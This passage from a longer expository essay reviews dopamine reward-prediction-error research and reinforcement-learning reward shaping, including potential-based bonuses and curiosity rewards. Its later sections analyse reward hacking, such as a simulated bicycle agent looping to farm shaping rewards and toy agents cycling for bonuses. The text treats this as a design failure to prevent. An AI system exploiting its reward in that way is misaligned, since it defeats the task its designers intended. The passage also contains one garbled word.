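A more radical challenge concerns the direction of learning. Temporal-difference learning looks forward, from a cue to what will follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals look back from a reward to find out what came before it. They can turn this memory into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

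P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a cue comes before every reward, but there are ten cues for each reward. The probability that a reward was preceded by the cue is 1, so theחance that a cue will be followed by a reward is 1 × 1/10, or 10%. In this theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

The light and juice can't decide between the theories, because both account for the classic results. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differed, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region where the evidence for reward prediction errors had been strong. Four of them show the disagreement well:

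- Mice new to the laboratory got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals reward prediction errors, the response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. It rose in every mouse.
- The response to a drop was larger after a long wait than after a short one. The standard theory predicts the reverse, since an early reward is the better surprise.
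- When the delay between a cue and its reward changed from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice soon adjusted their licking. The dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly, although a more distant reward should have a lower discounted value.
- In a sequence of two cues and a reward, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their simulation of the standard theory predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned the task.

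These results count against the usual versions of temporal-difference learning. But the theory makes no definite prediction until someone specifies how the animal divides its experience into states. Jeong and colleagues accept that some other division might fit their data, but object that this freedom makes the theory impossible to refute.

Defenders of prediction errors have used that freedom in latent-cause models, which assume that animals infer hidden contexts. In these models, an animal can keep its old memory for one context while learning a new rule for another. This could explain why an animal that has stopped responding to a cue starts again so quickly when the rewards return.

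The same laboratory tested this explanation in a January preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. When A led to sugar again, they relearned it within a few trials. Another group also heard A without sugar, but mixed with trials in which B still led to sugar. These mice relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

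If animals learn by looking back, each reward that follows B without A weakens the memory that A comes before rewards. One latent-cause model could also explain the difference between the two groups, because the rewarded trials with B might have kept the second group in the original context. A third group therefore heard A without sugar for five days before hearing B with sugar. According to latent-cause models, the memory of A should have been protected in its old context by the time B began, but these mice relearned A slowly too. In a further experiment, suppressing dopamine at the rewards after B preserved the memory of A.

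Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 pairings of a tone and sugar to learn the link, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn. The retrospective theory predicts this tenfold difference in pairings. The standard theory can fit it, because it allows any learning rate, but gives no reason to expect it.

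The three papers come from one laboratory, which also simulated the rival theories it tested. Another group might choose versions of those theories that fit the data better. The dispute is therefore open, but neither side treats dopamine as the reward itself.

### More than one signal

Later recordings suggest that dopamine neurons vary in the signals they send, whereas the 1997 theory assumed they all sent roughly the same one. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) reports that a discount factor of 0.66 best explained the activity of one neuron deep in a monkey's midbrain. A factor of 0 best explained another neuron nearer the surface, meaning that it responded only to the value of immediate rewards. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that the time horizon of dopamine signals changes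 gradually across the striatum, a large region that receives dopamine.

Different discount factors could help a brain separate the size of a reward from its delay. Suppose one cue promises a reward of 1 after one step, and another promises 1.23 after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, both cues have a value of about 0.9. With a factor of 0.5, the first is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.15. A cue's two values together determine both the size and the delay of its reward, which neither value does alone.

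Some dopamine signals may not concern value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), mice learned to choose an action according to a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how far a movement differed from what was expected, regardless of the result. This signal strengthened the association between a sound and the action the mice repeatedly took in response. It could not teach them which action would earn a reward, but it could stabilise a choice that reward prediction errors had already taught them.

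A dopamine signal based on repetition saves an animal from working out a familiar choice again. It should also strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones, because it doesn't depend on results.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Learning normally makes a reward prediction error smaller. In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this by acting on dopamine directly. A natural reward stops producing a dopamine burst once the animal expects it, but a drug causes one every time. *Disordered gambling* describes the predicted result as "hyper-learning" about the cues that accompany the drug.

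Let D be the part of the error that the drug adds. Simply adding D to the formula would not make the value grow forever. With an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.4, the learned value would settle at 1.4, as it would for a slightly larger natural reward. Redish therefore also gave the error a minimum, so that after a dose it can never fall below D:

δ = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

This leaves out discounting and any later rewards. If the learner again corrects half of each error, the first three experiences are:

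| Experience | Error, natural reward | New value | Error, drug | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 1.25 |

On the third dose, the ordinary calculation gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.4 = 0.35, so the minimum of 0.4 applies. Every later dose raises the value by another 0.2. After a hundred doses it would be about 20.7, while the value of the natural reward could never exceed 1. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* explains that the natural value stops growing once it matches the reward, because there is no error left to learn from.

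The reward is the same with every dose. An AI training program could fail in a similar way if a bug added a positive amount to the error after the grader had scored an output. Improving the grader wouldn't help, because the fault would come later in the calculation.

Later evidence supports part of the model. *Disordered gambling* cites measurements showing that, as Redish expected, dopamine rose at both the cue and the drug in animals that gave themselves cocaine. Results in people have been less clear. The model also attributes addiction to a chemical effect of drugs, so it doesn't easily explain compulsive gambling, where no drug raises the prediction error.

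The prediction that a drug's value grows without limit has held up less well. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) compared how hard rats would work for cocaine and for water sweetened with saccharin. Cocaine is a stimulant, and as it builds up it can make an animal work harder regardless of how much the animal values the drug. This could explain why the rats had seemed to value cocaine highly when each successive dose required more effort. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward so that the stimulation could wear off, the rats' effort for cocaine fell to about the level of their effort for sweet water, which did not change.

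Drug reward also involves more than dopamine. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* (2019) points out that rats and people respond very differently to heroin and cocaine, depending on their surroundings. This is hard to explain if all drugs are rewarding only because they increase dopamine.

*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) keeps the idea of a corrupted error but models decision-making at several levels. In this model, drugs gradually inflate the value of drug-seeking at the level of habit, while its value at the more abstract level stays low. A person can therefore judge that a drug is harmful, want to stop, and still keep taking it, which a model with a single growing value does not allow.

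## Whether the brain rewards its own discoveries

Dopamine can help an animal learn an association without making the association rewarding. A brain that rewarded its own discoveries would treat a new sight, a piece of news or a solved puzzle somewhat like food. Researchers have looked for this in cases where the discovery brings an animal or a person no other reward.

### New sights and sounds

Dopamine neurons often fire when an animal meets something new, even if no reward has ever followed it. In 1997, Horvitz, Stewart and Jacobs played unfamiliar tones to a cat and recorded a neuron that fired a burst after a tone, then briefly fired below its normal rate. It kept responding this way for many repetitions. Responses to less striking events fade faster, some within a few trials. The standard theory doesn't predict a burst here, because the tone is neither a reward nor a signal that one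 is coming.

In *Dopamine*, Kakade and Dayan (2002) proposed that dopamine neurons still signal a reward prediction error, but that the brain adds a novelty bonus before calculating it. They considered two ways of adding this bonus.

A novelty bonus adds to the reward itself. In one simulation, the bonus is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of times the stimulus has appeared. If it starts at 1, it is 0.5 on the second appearance and 0.04 on the twenty-fifth. The animal has no cue that the stimulus is coming, so the prediction error equals the bonus, and the dopamine burst shrinks with it. This closely resembles the visit-count bonus in game-playing agents and has the same drawback. If the bonus fades too slowly, the animal wastes time on new things that never lead to reward.

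A shaping bonus raises the value of being in an unfamiliar situation without changing the reward. Suppose it adds 1 to the value of the first moments of a new tone. The prediction error is +1 when the tone starts and −1 when those moments end, so the two cancel over the trial. The bonus can draw the animal's attention without changing which behaviour brings the most reward. It also produces a burst followed by a dip, like the one in the cat.

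The dip doesn't show which bonus the brain uses, because a novelty bonus that lasts slightly longer also produces a dip once the animal has had a few trials to learn. The two versions differ on the first trial, but the cat data were unclear for the early trials. Kakade and Dayan found no evidence of a bonus that grows the longer an animal stays away from a place, though the monkeys in most dopamine experiments had little chance to explore.

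People's choices also fit the idea of a novelty bonus. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, volunteers learned by trial and error which options paid. The model that best described their choices gave new options a higher starting value than familiar ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, varied with this bonus, and the response was stronger in people who scored higher on a measure of novelty-seeking.

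Dopamine's response to new things may be a response to surprise rather than novelty. A strange tone in a quiet laboratory is both unfamiliar and unexpected, and *Novelty or Surprise?* argues that dopamine researchers have confused the two. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reviews a brain-imaging study in which the dopamine-rich part of the midbrain responded to new items only when people did not expect something new. That looks more like a prediction error than a count of how often they had seen the item.

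The dopamine response to new cues also varies across the brain. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* compared two parts of the striatum in mice. At the back of the striatum, new cues caused a strong dopamine signal from the start. In the ventral striatum, a cue caused no such signal until the mice had learned that a reward followed it. If the brain added a single novelty bonus to every reward calculation, new cues should have caused a signal in both places from the start.

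The burst may instead represent how much the animal still has to find out. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* analysed earlier recordings and found that firing between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after a cue fitted the standard theory well. The paper suggests that the brief novelty response helps the brain represent its uncertainty. Simulated learners that used such a signal explored efficiently, which shows that the idea could work, but not that animals use it.

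### News that changes nothing

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) tested whether monkeys want information even when it can't improve their decisions. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, they gave two macaques a choice that had no effect on the rewards they received.

On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets. A few seconds later it got either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml), with equal probability whatever it had chosen. If it chose one colour, a shape appeared that showed which drink was coming, while the other colour was followed by a random shape. Within a few days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always did.

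The researchers also tested whether the monkeys preferred the early warning because it let them get their mouths ready and so enjoy the water more. In this version, a second, always informative shape appeared 1.5 seconds before the water on every trial, so the monkeys could prepare equally well whichever colour they chose. They still preferred to know sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched their choice.

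The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they presumed were dopamine neurons, based on their location and firing patterns. On average, these neurons responded more strongly to a target that was followed by information than to one that was not. The difference was modest. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one of each kind, the informative target produced the higher firing rate about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The monkey with the stronger preference for information also had the stronger neural signal. In the other monkey, the signal was larger on days when it chose information more often.

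Standard temporal-difference learning doesn't explain this. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the monkey expects 0.5. An informative shape raises that expectation to 1 or lowers it to 0. The resulting prediction errors, +0.5 and −0.5, average to zero, so the information has no value unless something else adds it.

Good news might count for more than bad news. If its effect were a fifth larger, the errors would be +0.6 and −0.5, averaging +0.05, and the monkey would prefer the informative colour without valuing knowledge for its own sake. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops a related explanation, in which looking forward to a reward is pleasant in itself and a happy surprise increases that pleasure. This model also accounts for a later experiment in which monkeys preferred a target that always led to an informative shape over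 one that did so half the time, and preferred that one over a target that never did.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka prefer a third explanation. Learning from prediction errors works best when cues signal rewards early, so an animal that seeks out such cues helps its own learning system. They compare this with the intrinsic reward that Barto and colleagues proposed for machines. They acknowledge that their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The experiment does show that monkeys will choose information they can't use, at least when it concerns water.

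### The moment of insight

A person who solves a puzzle makes an association that nobody supplied. In the remote associates test, which Mednick based on his theory of distant associations, people look for a word that links three others. For "house", "bark" and "apple", the answer is "tree". Some people work through the possibilities, while for others the answer comes suddenly, with a feeling of pleasure and certainty.

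In *Ultra-high-field fMRI insights on insight* (2018), Tik, Sladky and colleagues scanned 29 people in Vienna as they attempted 48 puzzles of this kind in German. Participants pressed a button when they had an answer, and after each puzzle they rated their feeling of insight from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a solution as high-insight if the rating was above that person's average for the session. At the button press, the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons were more active for high-insight solutions than for low-insight ones.

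When participants pressed the button, nobody had told them whether they were right, and 29% of the answers they proposed in the scanner were incorrect. The nucleus accumbens therefore couldn't have been responding to an outside check on the answer, and a feeling of having found something is enough to explain its activity.

Yongtaek Oh, John Kounios and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people solved anagrams, a method that shows timing far more precisely than a scanner. When people solved an anagram by insight, a burst of fast gamma waves appeared over the prefrontal cortex about half a second before they pressed the button. In some people, a second burst followed about a tenth of a second later. The researchers traced part of this second burst to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in learning about rewards. Drexel University's *Aha! + Aaaah*, an account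 of the 2020 study, reports that only people who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to reward showed the second burst.

The interval is so short that the researchers doubt the second burst reflects a conscious judgement that the answer was good. People with low sensitivity to reward had nearly as many insights, so solving a puzzle by insight evidently doesn't depend on that burst. Drexel University suggests that reward sensitivity might predict who develops creative abilities, but the study did not follow participants long enough to test this.

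Neither experiment measured dopamine. Tik and colleagues measured blood oxygen, which rises when a region becomes more active, and that can happen for many reasons. Oh and colleagues measured voltages. Tik and colleagues also say they could not show a causal relationship, so the activity could be a by-product of feeling pleased.

Even if researchers recorded a dopamine burst at the moment of insight, it wouldn't necessarily mean that the brain rewards insight itself. The participants were trying to solve puzzles, so finding an answer also meant succeeding at the task. If a person values success at 1 and thinks there is a 30% chance of it, finding the answer raises the expected value from 0.3 to nearly 1. This produces a prediction error of about 0.7 without any special reward for discovery. To rule this out, researchers would need to study insights that don't help with anything the person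 is trying to do.

### Practising alone

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by listening to an adult and then practising, usually without any food or audience. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in finches as they sang. On some repetitions, a loudspeaker played noise over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to have sung it badly. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a distortion could have occurred but didn't. The size of the response depended on how often the distortion occurred.

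This is the same pattern seen in the monkey that didn't get the juice it expected, but with song quality in place of juice. The bird's brain must compare the sound with some internal standard, turn the result into a score, and compare the score with what it expected.

Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 followed young birds as they learned to sing, without the loudspeaker. Gadagkar's group measured dopamine in the part of the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, that controls song. Dopamine rose after a rendition that was closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts, and fell after one that was further away. Suppose the recent attempts average 0.6 on some scale of quality. A rendition of 0.7 produces a positive signal, but the same rendition produces none once the average reaches 0.7. The signal also predicted how the song would change. A group at Duke University found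 that dopamine tracked song quality from one rendition to the next, and that brain areas that control singing triggered part of its release through another chemical, acetylcholine.

The finches are the best evidence that dopamine can train an animal to meet an internal standard. But that standard comes largely from the adult's song, so the bird is getting better at copying rather than discovering something new. The closest AI equivalent would be a grader that scores how closely an output resembles a stored example.

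In 2023, Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues let mice wander around an empty arena and used software to divide their movements into units lasting less than a second, such as a turn or a pause. Dopamine in the striatum rose and fell with these units even though there was no task, cue or food. When a movement coincided with more dopamine, the mouse's sequence of movements became more varied for a few seconds, and the mouse used that movement more often over the next few minutes. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine during a movement they had chosen, that movement also became more common.

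The result shows that dopamine can shape behaviour when no one is giving rewards. It doesn't explain why dopamine was higher after one turn than after another, and nothing indicates that the mice had discovered anything.

Some of the variation in dopamine may have no cause in behaviour. NYU Langone describes a study in which Anne Krok, Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues measured dopamine and acetylcholine in mice that could run on a wheel or rest. About twice a second, dopamine surged as acetylcholine dipped, or the reverse. The cycle continued whether the mice were running or still, and it was present well before they received any water. Researchers think that high dopamine combined with low acetylcholine allows brain connections to change. Tritsch suggests that the rhythm might prompt the brain to reflect on past events and learn from them, but the team did not show that the mice learned anything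 at those moments.

Jonathan Tang, Rui Costa and colleagues studied how a mouse works out which of its movements led to a reward. They put wireless sensors on mice, used a computer to sort the movements into types, and used light to activate dopamine neurons whenever a mouse made one particular type of movement. The mouse moved of its own accord, but the researchers had chosen in advance which movement would trigger the light.

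According to the Allen Institute, where Costa is president, the mice quickly changed their whole pattern of behaviour. At first they made the target movement more often, along with similar movements and those they had made in the few seconds before the dopamine. They made dissimilar movements less often. With more experience, the mice narrowed their behaviour to the movement that triggered the dopamine. When the dopamine depended on two movements in sequence, they learned more slowly if the two were further apart in time. They also refined the later movement sooner than the earlier one.

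A burst of dopamine at first strengthens many things that were going on at about the right time, most of them irrelevant. The mouse finds which movement causes the burst only because it keeps trying, and the movements that don't cause it gradually drop out. If a person's insight produced a single burst and they never tested the idea, nothing would remove the accidental associations.

### A reward for a thought

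Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that people can receive a reward merely by thinking, and he proposes a mechanism for it. If somebody important says something puzzling to you and you realise an hour later that it was a compliment, you feel pleasure at once, although nothing in the outside world has changed. Barto had earlier allowed for such cases by saying that recalling a memory could trigger a reward signal.

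He first argues that genes might equip a brain to recognise a large spider in view and produce a negative reward, but they can't do the same for the belief that there is a spider behind the sofa, because beliefs depend on concepts each person learns. If the negative reward came only from seeing the spider, closing one's eyes would stop it. A learner that kept adjusting its expectations to such rewards would eventually conclude that an unseen spider is harmless.

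Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain learns to predict its built-in reactions from its own thoughts, and that these predictions feed into the reward. A thought that resembles the sight of a spider then produces real negative reward, and having the thought with closed eyes doesn't teach the person to ignore it. He applies the same idea to compassion for people far away and to pride, which he thinks people feel when they briefly imagine how they look to others.

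Byrnes supports this hypothesis with everyday examples and evolutionary reasoning rather than brain recordings. The compliment example has a simpler explanation. Realising that someone important likes you raises the value you expect from the future, just as solving a puzzle does, and that alone causes a positive prediction error. If only expectations are involved, a thought that never leads to anything good should lose its appeal with repetition, whereas a thought that produces its own reward can stay pleasant indefinitely.

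A system rewarded by its own thoughts could get as much reward from imagining a discovery as from making one, unless something outside the thought keeps its predictions accurate. In Byrnes's account of compassion, the brain updates its predictions when other people are physically present and stops when they are absent. Ideas about mathematics or chemistry have no obvious equivalent to that physical presence.

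### When irrelevant things feel important

If dopamine marks what matters, people whose brains release it at the wrong moments should find importance where there is none. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that psychosis often begins this way. He argued that the timing of dopamine bursts does not match events, so a passing car or a stranger's cough seems specially meaningful. He called this "aberrant salience", where salience is the power to attract attention and drive behaviour. In his account, a delusion is the person's attempt to explain a long series of such experiences.

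Several observations fit Kapur's account. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, can cause psychosis in people who have never had it. Most antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors. Brain scans with radioactive tracers show that people with schizophrenia produce more dopamine in the striatum, on average, than other people. The account also explains why patients on medication often say that a delusion bothers them less before they stop believing it. The drug makes new experiences seem less significant, but the person still has to abandon the delusion that explained earlier ones.

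Direct tests have given mixed results. In 2009, Jonathan Roiser and colleagues showed people a picture, then had them respond quickly to a target for money. One feature of the picture, such as its colour, predicted the chance of a reward, and another was irrelevant. If someone responds faster after pictures with a particular irrelevant feature, that feature has acquired unwarranted salience. Overall, medicated patients with schizophrenia showed no more unwarranted salience than healthy people, although patients with delusions showed more than those without. The patients also made less use of the feature that predicted reward than healthy people did.

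Critics raise other problems. The extra dopamine is greatest in the upper part of the striatum, which is involved more in habits and planning than in the reward functions Kapur emphasised. The tracer scans average over many minutes, so they can show excess dopamine but not that it arrives at the wrong time, which is the account's central claim. Some patients don't improve when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. Xanomeline, which American regulators approved in 2024 in combination with another drug, relieves psychosis by acting on acetylcholine receptors, although it may also reduce dopamine release indirectly. The account also does little to explain why delusions so often concern other people and their intentions.

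Tritsch suggests that a fault in the rhythm of dopamine and acetylcholine could strengthen too many connections, so that a person "learns" of events that never took place. His experiments were on healthy mice, so for now this is speculation.

Kapur's theory may not fully explain psychosis, but it describes a plausible way for a system to go wrong. A false link that happens to coincide with a dopamine burst would feel as significant as a true one.

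### Which machine signal comes closest

A dopamine burst behaves like a reward prediction error, so the bonuses given to machines must correspond to what the brain counts as reward before it calculates that error, not to the burst itself. Three findings help to compare the machine bonuses with the brain's reward.

| Finding | Would a novelty bonus produce it? | Would a prediction-error bonus? | Would a reward for learning progress? |
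|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts at a new tone fade with repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there was something to learn |
| Monkeys choose informative shapes over random ones | No | No, it favours the random ones | No |
| Dopamine in young finches rises when a song improves on recent attempts | No | No | Partly |

The dopamine burst fades as a tone repeats, but this doesn't show whether the burst signals novelty, surprise or learning progress, because the tone becomes familiar, predictable and fully learned at about the same time. *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* suggests that dopamine's response to new events signals expected learning progress, but the evidence it cites fits a novelty bonus equally well.

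The monkey experiment is more informative because the random shapes were a kind of noisy television. Every trial began with a shape the monkey couldn't predict, which carried 1 bit of surprise. An informative shape also revealed the size of the drink, but after a random shape the drink carried a second bit of surprise. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error would therefore have chosen the random colour, but the monkeys chose the informative one. Novelty and learning progress don't explain this choice either, because the monkeys kept making it after they had seen both sets of shapes many times and learned what they meant. They seem to have wanted less uncertainty about their water, and neither prediction error, novelty nor learning progress is a good model of that.

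The finches' signal is closer to an ordinary reward prediction error, with the reward supplied by an internal grader, than to learning progress. It does resemble learning progress in that it compares the present with the recent past and falls when performance gets worse. But learning progress measures how well a learner predicts, while the finches' signal measures how well the bird sings. A bird that could already predict its own bad singing perfectly would make no more learning progress, even though it could still improve its song.

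Of the three bonuses, the novelty bonus has the most support. Dopamine neurons respond directly to new things, and people choose as if new options were worth more. The new thing may also have to be unexpected, though. There is good evidence that prediction error teaches the brain, including about neutral events, but the monkeys' choices are evidence against the idea that animals seek it for its own sake.

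Dopamine also differs from a programmed bonus because dopamine neurons don't all send the same signal. In a program, the designer adds one bonus to one reward, and every part learns from the total. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) reviews evidence that dopamine neurons also carry signals about unpleasant and alerting events. A burst of activity at a strange noise may therefore be more like an alert than a reward.

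A discovery has to be true as well as new, and none of these experiments shows dopamine rising because an animal has found a real link. Researchers could come closer to testing this by recording dopamine while animals choose, with no food or water as a reward, between sound sequences that follow a learnable rule and random ones. If learning progress is rewarding, the animals should favour the learnable sequences until they have mastered the rule and then lose interest, and dopamine should be highest while their predictions are improving. If surprise is rewarding, they should keep choosing the random sequences.

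## Adding a bonus without changing the task

Barto and Şimşek warn that a learner may pursue intrinsic rewards at the expense of the task. This warning applies to any added reward, even one meant to guide the learner towards a goal.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach the goal by luck, so they added a reward for heading towards it. They didn't penalise riding away, so the program learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward each time it turned back towards the goal.

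The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller case. An agent starts at A and can step to B. From B it can step back to A or go on to a goal, which is worth 3 and ends the run. The designers add a bonus of 1 for every step from A to B, and the step back costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

Going back and forth for ever earns the bonus on every second step, for a return of

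1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent therefore cycles. Without the bonus, going to the goal would have a return of 2.7 and cycling would earn nothing.

Designers can shrink the bonus until the unwanted behaviour stops. Here, reaching the goal is worth more to the agent than collecting the bonus if the bonus is below about 0.63. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the bonus has to be below about 0.06, because a more patient agent values an endless supply of small rewards more highly.

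Mistakes of this kind are common in published work. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a review of 19 papers on training self-driving cars. Thirteen of them used shaping rewards, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and his colleagues examined eight of the thirteen in detail and found that none explicitly separated the shaping reward from the reward for the real task or discussed whether the shaping was safe. The review also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing, it ends with 3, while the parked car has 0.

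### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It can be a rough guess at how promising the state is, such as how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that this bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. Every policy that was best for the task reward alone is still best, and no other policy becomes best.

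The proof adds up the bonuses. Let Φ₀ be the potential of the first state, Φ₁ that of the second, and so on. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel, as the losses do in Mittal and Gupta's hidden test, but here they cancel even with discounting. As the run gets longer, the power of γ in front of the last potential shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ₀. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. The same sum applies from any later state, so the bonus can't change which action is best there either.

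In the small example, let B have a potential of 1, and A and the goal a potential of 0:

| Step | Bonus |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B back to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| B to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

One lap from A to B and back has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so cycling forever has a return of zero. Going to the goal has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as without the bonus.

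The discount factor inside the bonus is easy to forget. If the designers gave 1 for the step to B and took away 1 for the step back, each lap would earn the agent a net 0.1, because the penalty comes one step later and counts for less. Cycling forever would then be worth about 0.53.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other form of added bonus is safe for every task, though another bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a plain bonus of 0.5 for each step from A to B does no harm when the goal is worth 3, because going to the goal returns 3.2 and cycling returns about 2.63. If the goal is worth only 2, going to it returns 2.3, so the agent cycles instead. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

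### The best policy and the way there

The original proof covers runs that never end, or that end in one fixed final state. But many training runs stop after a set number of steps, wherever the agent is. If a run in the small example stops after three steps with the agent at B, the bonuses add up to 0.9³ × 1, or about 0.73, instead of zero. The agent can then gain by choosing where to be when the run stops. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Grzes (2017) with the solution, which is to count the potential as zero at the end of every run.

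A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns only the best policy, not whether a learner finds it or how quickly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of what each action is worth. In the small example, the bonus has the same effect as raising the agent's initial estimate for every action at B by 1.

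Good first guesses can make the task trivial. Suppose the designers set each potential to the true value of the state, which is 2.7 for A and 3 for B. Including the task reward, the step from A to B now scores 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0, and the step from B to the goal scores 3 − 3 = 0. The step back to A scores 0.9 × 2.7 − 3 = −0.57. The agent can therefore choose the right moves by comparing immediate scores, without looking ahead. Designers who knew these values would already have solved the task, however. If designers mistakenly give a dead end a high potential, the agent starts by overrating it and may not correct the error before training ends.

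Knox adds that people often overlook another assumption, that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. A neural network doesn't, because changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this kind of shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses, which made them easier to tune.

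### Why curiosity bonuses don't fit

Each state has a fixed potential, so a given step always earns the same bonus. A curiosity bonus depends on what the learner has already seen and learned, so the same step usually earns less when repeated. Fixed potentials cannot produce such rewards, and most curiosity bonuses have no matching penalty for going back.

If a bonus fades, only the task reward is left in the end. But a noisy television can keep a prediction-error bonus from fading, and some programs restart their visit counts with every run, which brings the bonus back. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* accepts that intrinsic rewards may change the best policy, but defends them because agents learn better policies with them in experiments. A bonus that slightly distorts the task can still help an agent that would otherwise never find any task reward.

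### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues looked for a way to keep the agent's curiosity without the distortion. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the agent its curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of a run, then subtracts the whole amount, adjusted for discounting. Suppose a run has four steps, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent earns bonuses of 1 on the first and third steps. Measured from the start of the run, these are worth 1 and 0.81, or 1.81 in total. On the fourth step the program subtracts 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9, or about 2.48. Measured from the start, this is worth 0.9³ × 2.48 = 1.81, so it exactly cancels the bonuses.

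The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. Visit counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation meet this condition. It rules out empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its actions have a large influence on what follows.

If the total is always zero, the bonus would not affect a perfect learner. The method works because real learners respond to the bonus immediately but take much longer to connect it with the subtraction at the end of the run. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay, and the bonus guides the agent only until the agent learns to account for the subtraction.

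The large subtraction also makes places the agent reaches late in a run look bad, although an explorer should often be heading for those places. A second version therefore first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final adjustment is zero on average.

The researchers tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n counted the agent's visits to a position during the current run. The table gives the training steps each agent needed, in millions, followed by the average length of its runs afterwards:

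| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95; 35.9 steps | never; 634.8 | never; 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 2.29; 37.1 | never; 635.9 | never; 634.7 |
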